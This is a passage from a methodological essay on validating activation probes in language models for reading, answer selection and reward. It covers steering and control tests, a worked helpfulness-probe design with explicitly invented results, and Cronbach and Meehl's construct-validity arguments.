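Steering along the probe moved the rating by an average of about 1.6 points in the expected direction across all eight cases, but the probe beat every random direction in only four of them. A good result for one state doesn't carry over to another, or even to the same state in another model. The focus probe did very well in Llama 3B and had no effect in Llama 1B, while the wellbeing probe had a large effect in Llama 1B and a small one in Llama 3B.

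Twenty random directions were barely enough to show significance. The smallest p-value they allow is 1/21, or half that (0.024) when the researcher predicts the sign of the effect. Correcting for eight tests raised this to 0.048, which was still significant only because four tests tied for the smallest value. If only three had tied, the corrected value would have been 0.063, and none of the eight tests would have been significant.

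The focus probe in Llama 1B also shows why a direction needs to be validated separately for each conclusion drawn from it. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along it at the same strength, the outside model picked the more focused response 18 times out of 20. There is good evidence that the direction changes how focused the text sounds, but none that it changes how focused the model rates itself.

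The ratings also had poor discriminant validity. The rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had a standardised association of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Martorell and Bianchi attribute this to the ratings rather than the probes, because the probes had passed separate tests.

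### Which tests each use requires

| Test | Reading | Selection | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements | On realistic inputs | On answers to the same prompt | On answers from before and during training |
| Control task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random-concept test and placebo directions | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a training run with a placebo as the reward |
| Text-only baselines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
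| Edited pairs | For likely confounds | For confounds that vary among the candidates | For anything the policy could increase, including extreme amounts |
| New domains | If inputs will vary | If prompts will vary | Yes, because training produces new kinds of answer |
| Calibration | If people read scores as probabilities | Only if low scores lead to rejection | No, though the scale affects training |
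| Steering and ablation | For claims about the model's own state | For claims about the model's own state | For claims about the model's own state, and if the reward reads the policy's activations |
| Withheld measure | No | On the answers selected at the largest n | Throughout training |

Training with a placebo reward shows how much of an improvement would have happened anyway, for example because training made the model better at following the required format.

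### A design for a helpfulness direction

Suppose a developer wants to use a helpfulness direction to choose the best of 16 answers from one model. The developer defines a helpful answer as one that enables people to do what they asked for help with. The developer can then measure helpfulness in a second way, by having volunteers try to complete the task using only the answer.

The dataset has 4,000 requests, 500 in each of eight subjects such as cooking and spreadsheets, with 16 answers to each request. The developer splits the data by subject, so no request appears on both sides of a split.

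1. In five subjects, raters compare two answers to each request. The direction is the average difference between the activations of the preferred and rejected answers.
2. A sixth subject is for choosing the layer and the way of combining tokens.
3. The last two subjects stay sealed until the developer has fixed everything else, including the pass marks. New raters then compare one pair of answers per request, and volunteers try the tasks.

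Fixing thresholds early prevents the developer from lowering them after a disappointing result. The capitulation study fixed its AUROC gate at 0.70 in this way. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) set four such gates and dropped one model and dataset combination that failed a negative control. Its researchers also found that an earlier version of their code mistakenly recorded activations from the model's output, when the probe was supposed to see only the prompt. Any design should include an automatic check for such leaks.

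The table gives a set of pass marks and some invented results.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly in each sealed subject | at least 60% | 64% and 62% |
| Gain over a probe fitted on labels shuffled among pairs with a similar length difference | at least 5 points | 6 points |
| Comparison with 99 placebo directions | beats all of them | beats all of them |
| Gain over the best text-only baseline | at least 5 points | 6 points |
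| Rise in score from padding, as a share of the fall from a serious error | at most 20% | 80% |
| Gain in completed tasks, best-of-16 against a random answer | at least 5 points | 1 point |

The pass marks are judgements, but they should have reasons. Under the normal model used earlier, ranking 60% of pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.31 and a best-of-16 gain of about 0.55 standard deviations. A much smaller gain may not justify generating 16 answers. The last pass mark is 5 points because, with 1,000 requests, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 points.

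This probe has failed, despite passing the first four tests. It agrees with new raters partly because they share the original raters' taste for long answers, and selecting answers by its score hardly helps people finish tasks. It passed the shuffled-label control because it does detect something besides length, and that control shows only that length isn't the whole explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl say a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Here, the editors might have added useful details by accident, so raters should check beforehand that the padded answers are no more helpful than the originals. If the padded answers are no more helpful, the developer could add padded examples to the fitting data and try again. The new probe would need two new sealed subjects, because the developer has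 seen the results from the old ones.

If a later version of the probe passes every test, it is valid for choosing among 16 answers from this model to similar requests. Using it as a reward would require a trial training run in which volunteers keep testing the policy's answers. The developer should decide beforehand to stop the run if the probe's score rises by, say, half a standard deviation and task completion does not rise.

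### If there is no independent standard of quality

A critic could object that a probe can't be validated because nobody has a true measure of quality to compare it with. Raters disagree, and their judgements could be worse than the probe's.

Cronbach and Meehl answer this objection with the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch. The height of a column of mercury roughly agreed with touch, but observers agreed more closely on the height than on how hot something felt, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. The thermometer became the standard, although scientists had first accepted it because it agreed with touch, which is less reliable.

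We could come to trust a probe over its raters in a similar way. Suppose the probe and the raters disagree about some answers, and volunteers complete more tasks with the answers that the probe prefers. If this happens repeatedly, in different subjects and with different kinds of evidence, we would have good reason to trust the probe over the raters. Without such evidence, trusting the probe whenever it disagrees with people risks the "delusion" that Cronbach and Meehl warn about.

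The comparison with temperature is limited because the best answer to a question about leap years depends on who is asking, unlike the melting point of ice. Cronbach and Meehl accept that people who define a construct differently can't share a validation. If one person counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them. The objection is therefore a good argument against validating a probe for quality in general, but a much weaker one for task completion or factual accuracy.

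### If reward models face a lower standard

Another objection is that it is unfair to demand all these tests of a probe when developers train large models on reward models that nobody has put through them. This is partly right, because developers should apply the same tests to a probe and a reward model that do the same job. A developer choosing between the two should test both on the same data. A probe that fails the padding test may still be the better choice if the reward model does worse on it.

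The known faults of reward models are a reason to test them more. Several favour attractive faces, and a policy trained on a reward model can get worse as the reward scores it earns rise.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on what the developer claims. A developer who claims only that selecting by a score helps customers finish more tasks can test that directly, without showing that the score measures helpfulness. Wang and colleagues provide this kind of evidence for reward models by comparing the trained policies' win rates as well as the reward models' accuracy. A claim that a direction measures helpfulness, honesty or belief is broader, and people may rely on it in situations nobody has tested. For such claims, Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test, and recommend that people use its scores only as suggestions to confirm by other means until the evidence is in.
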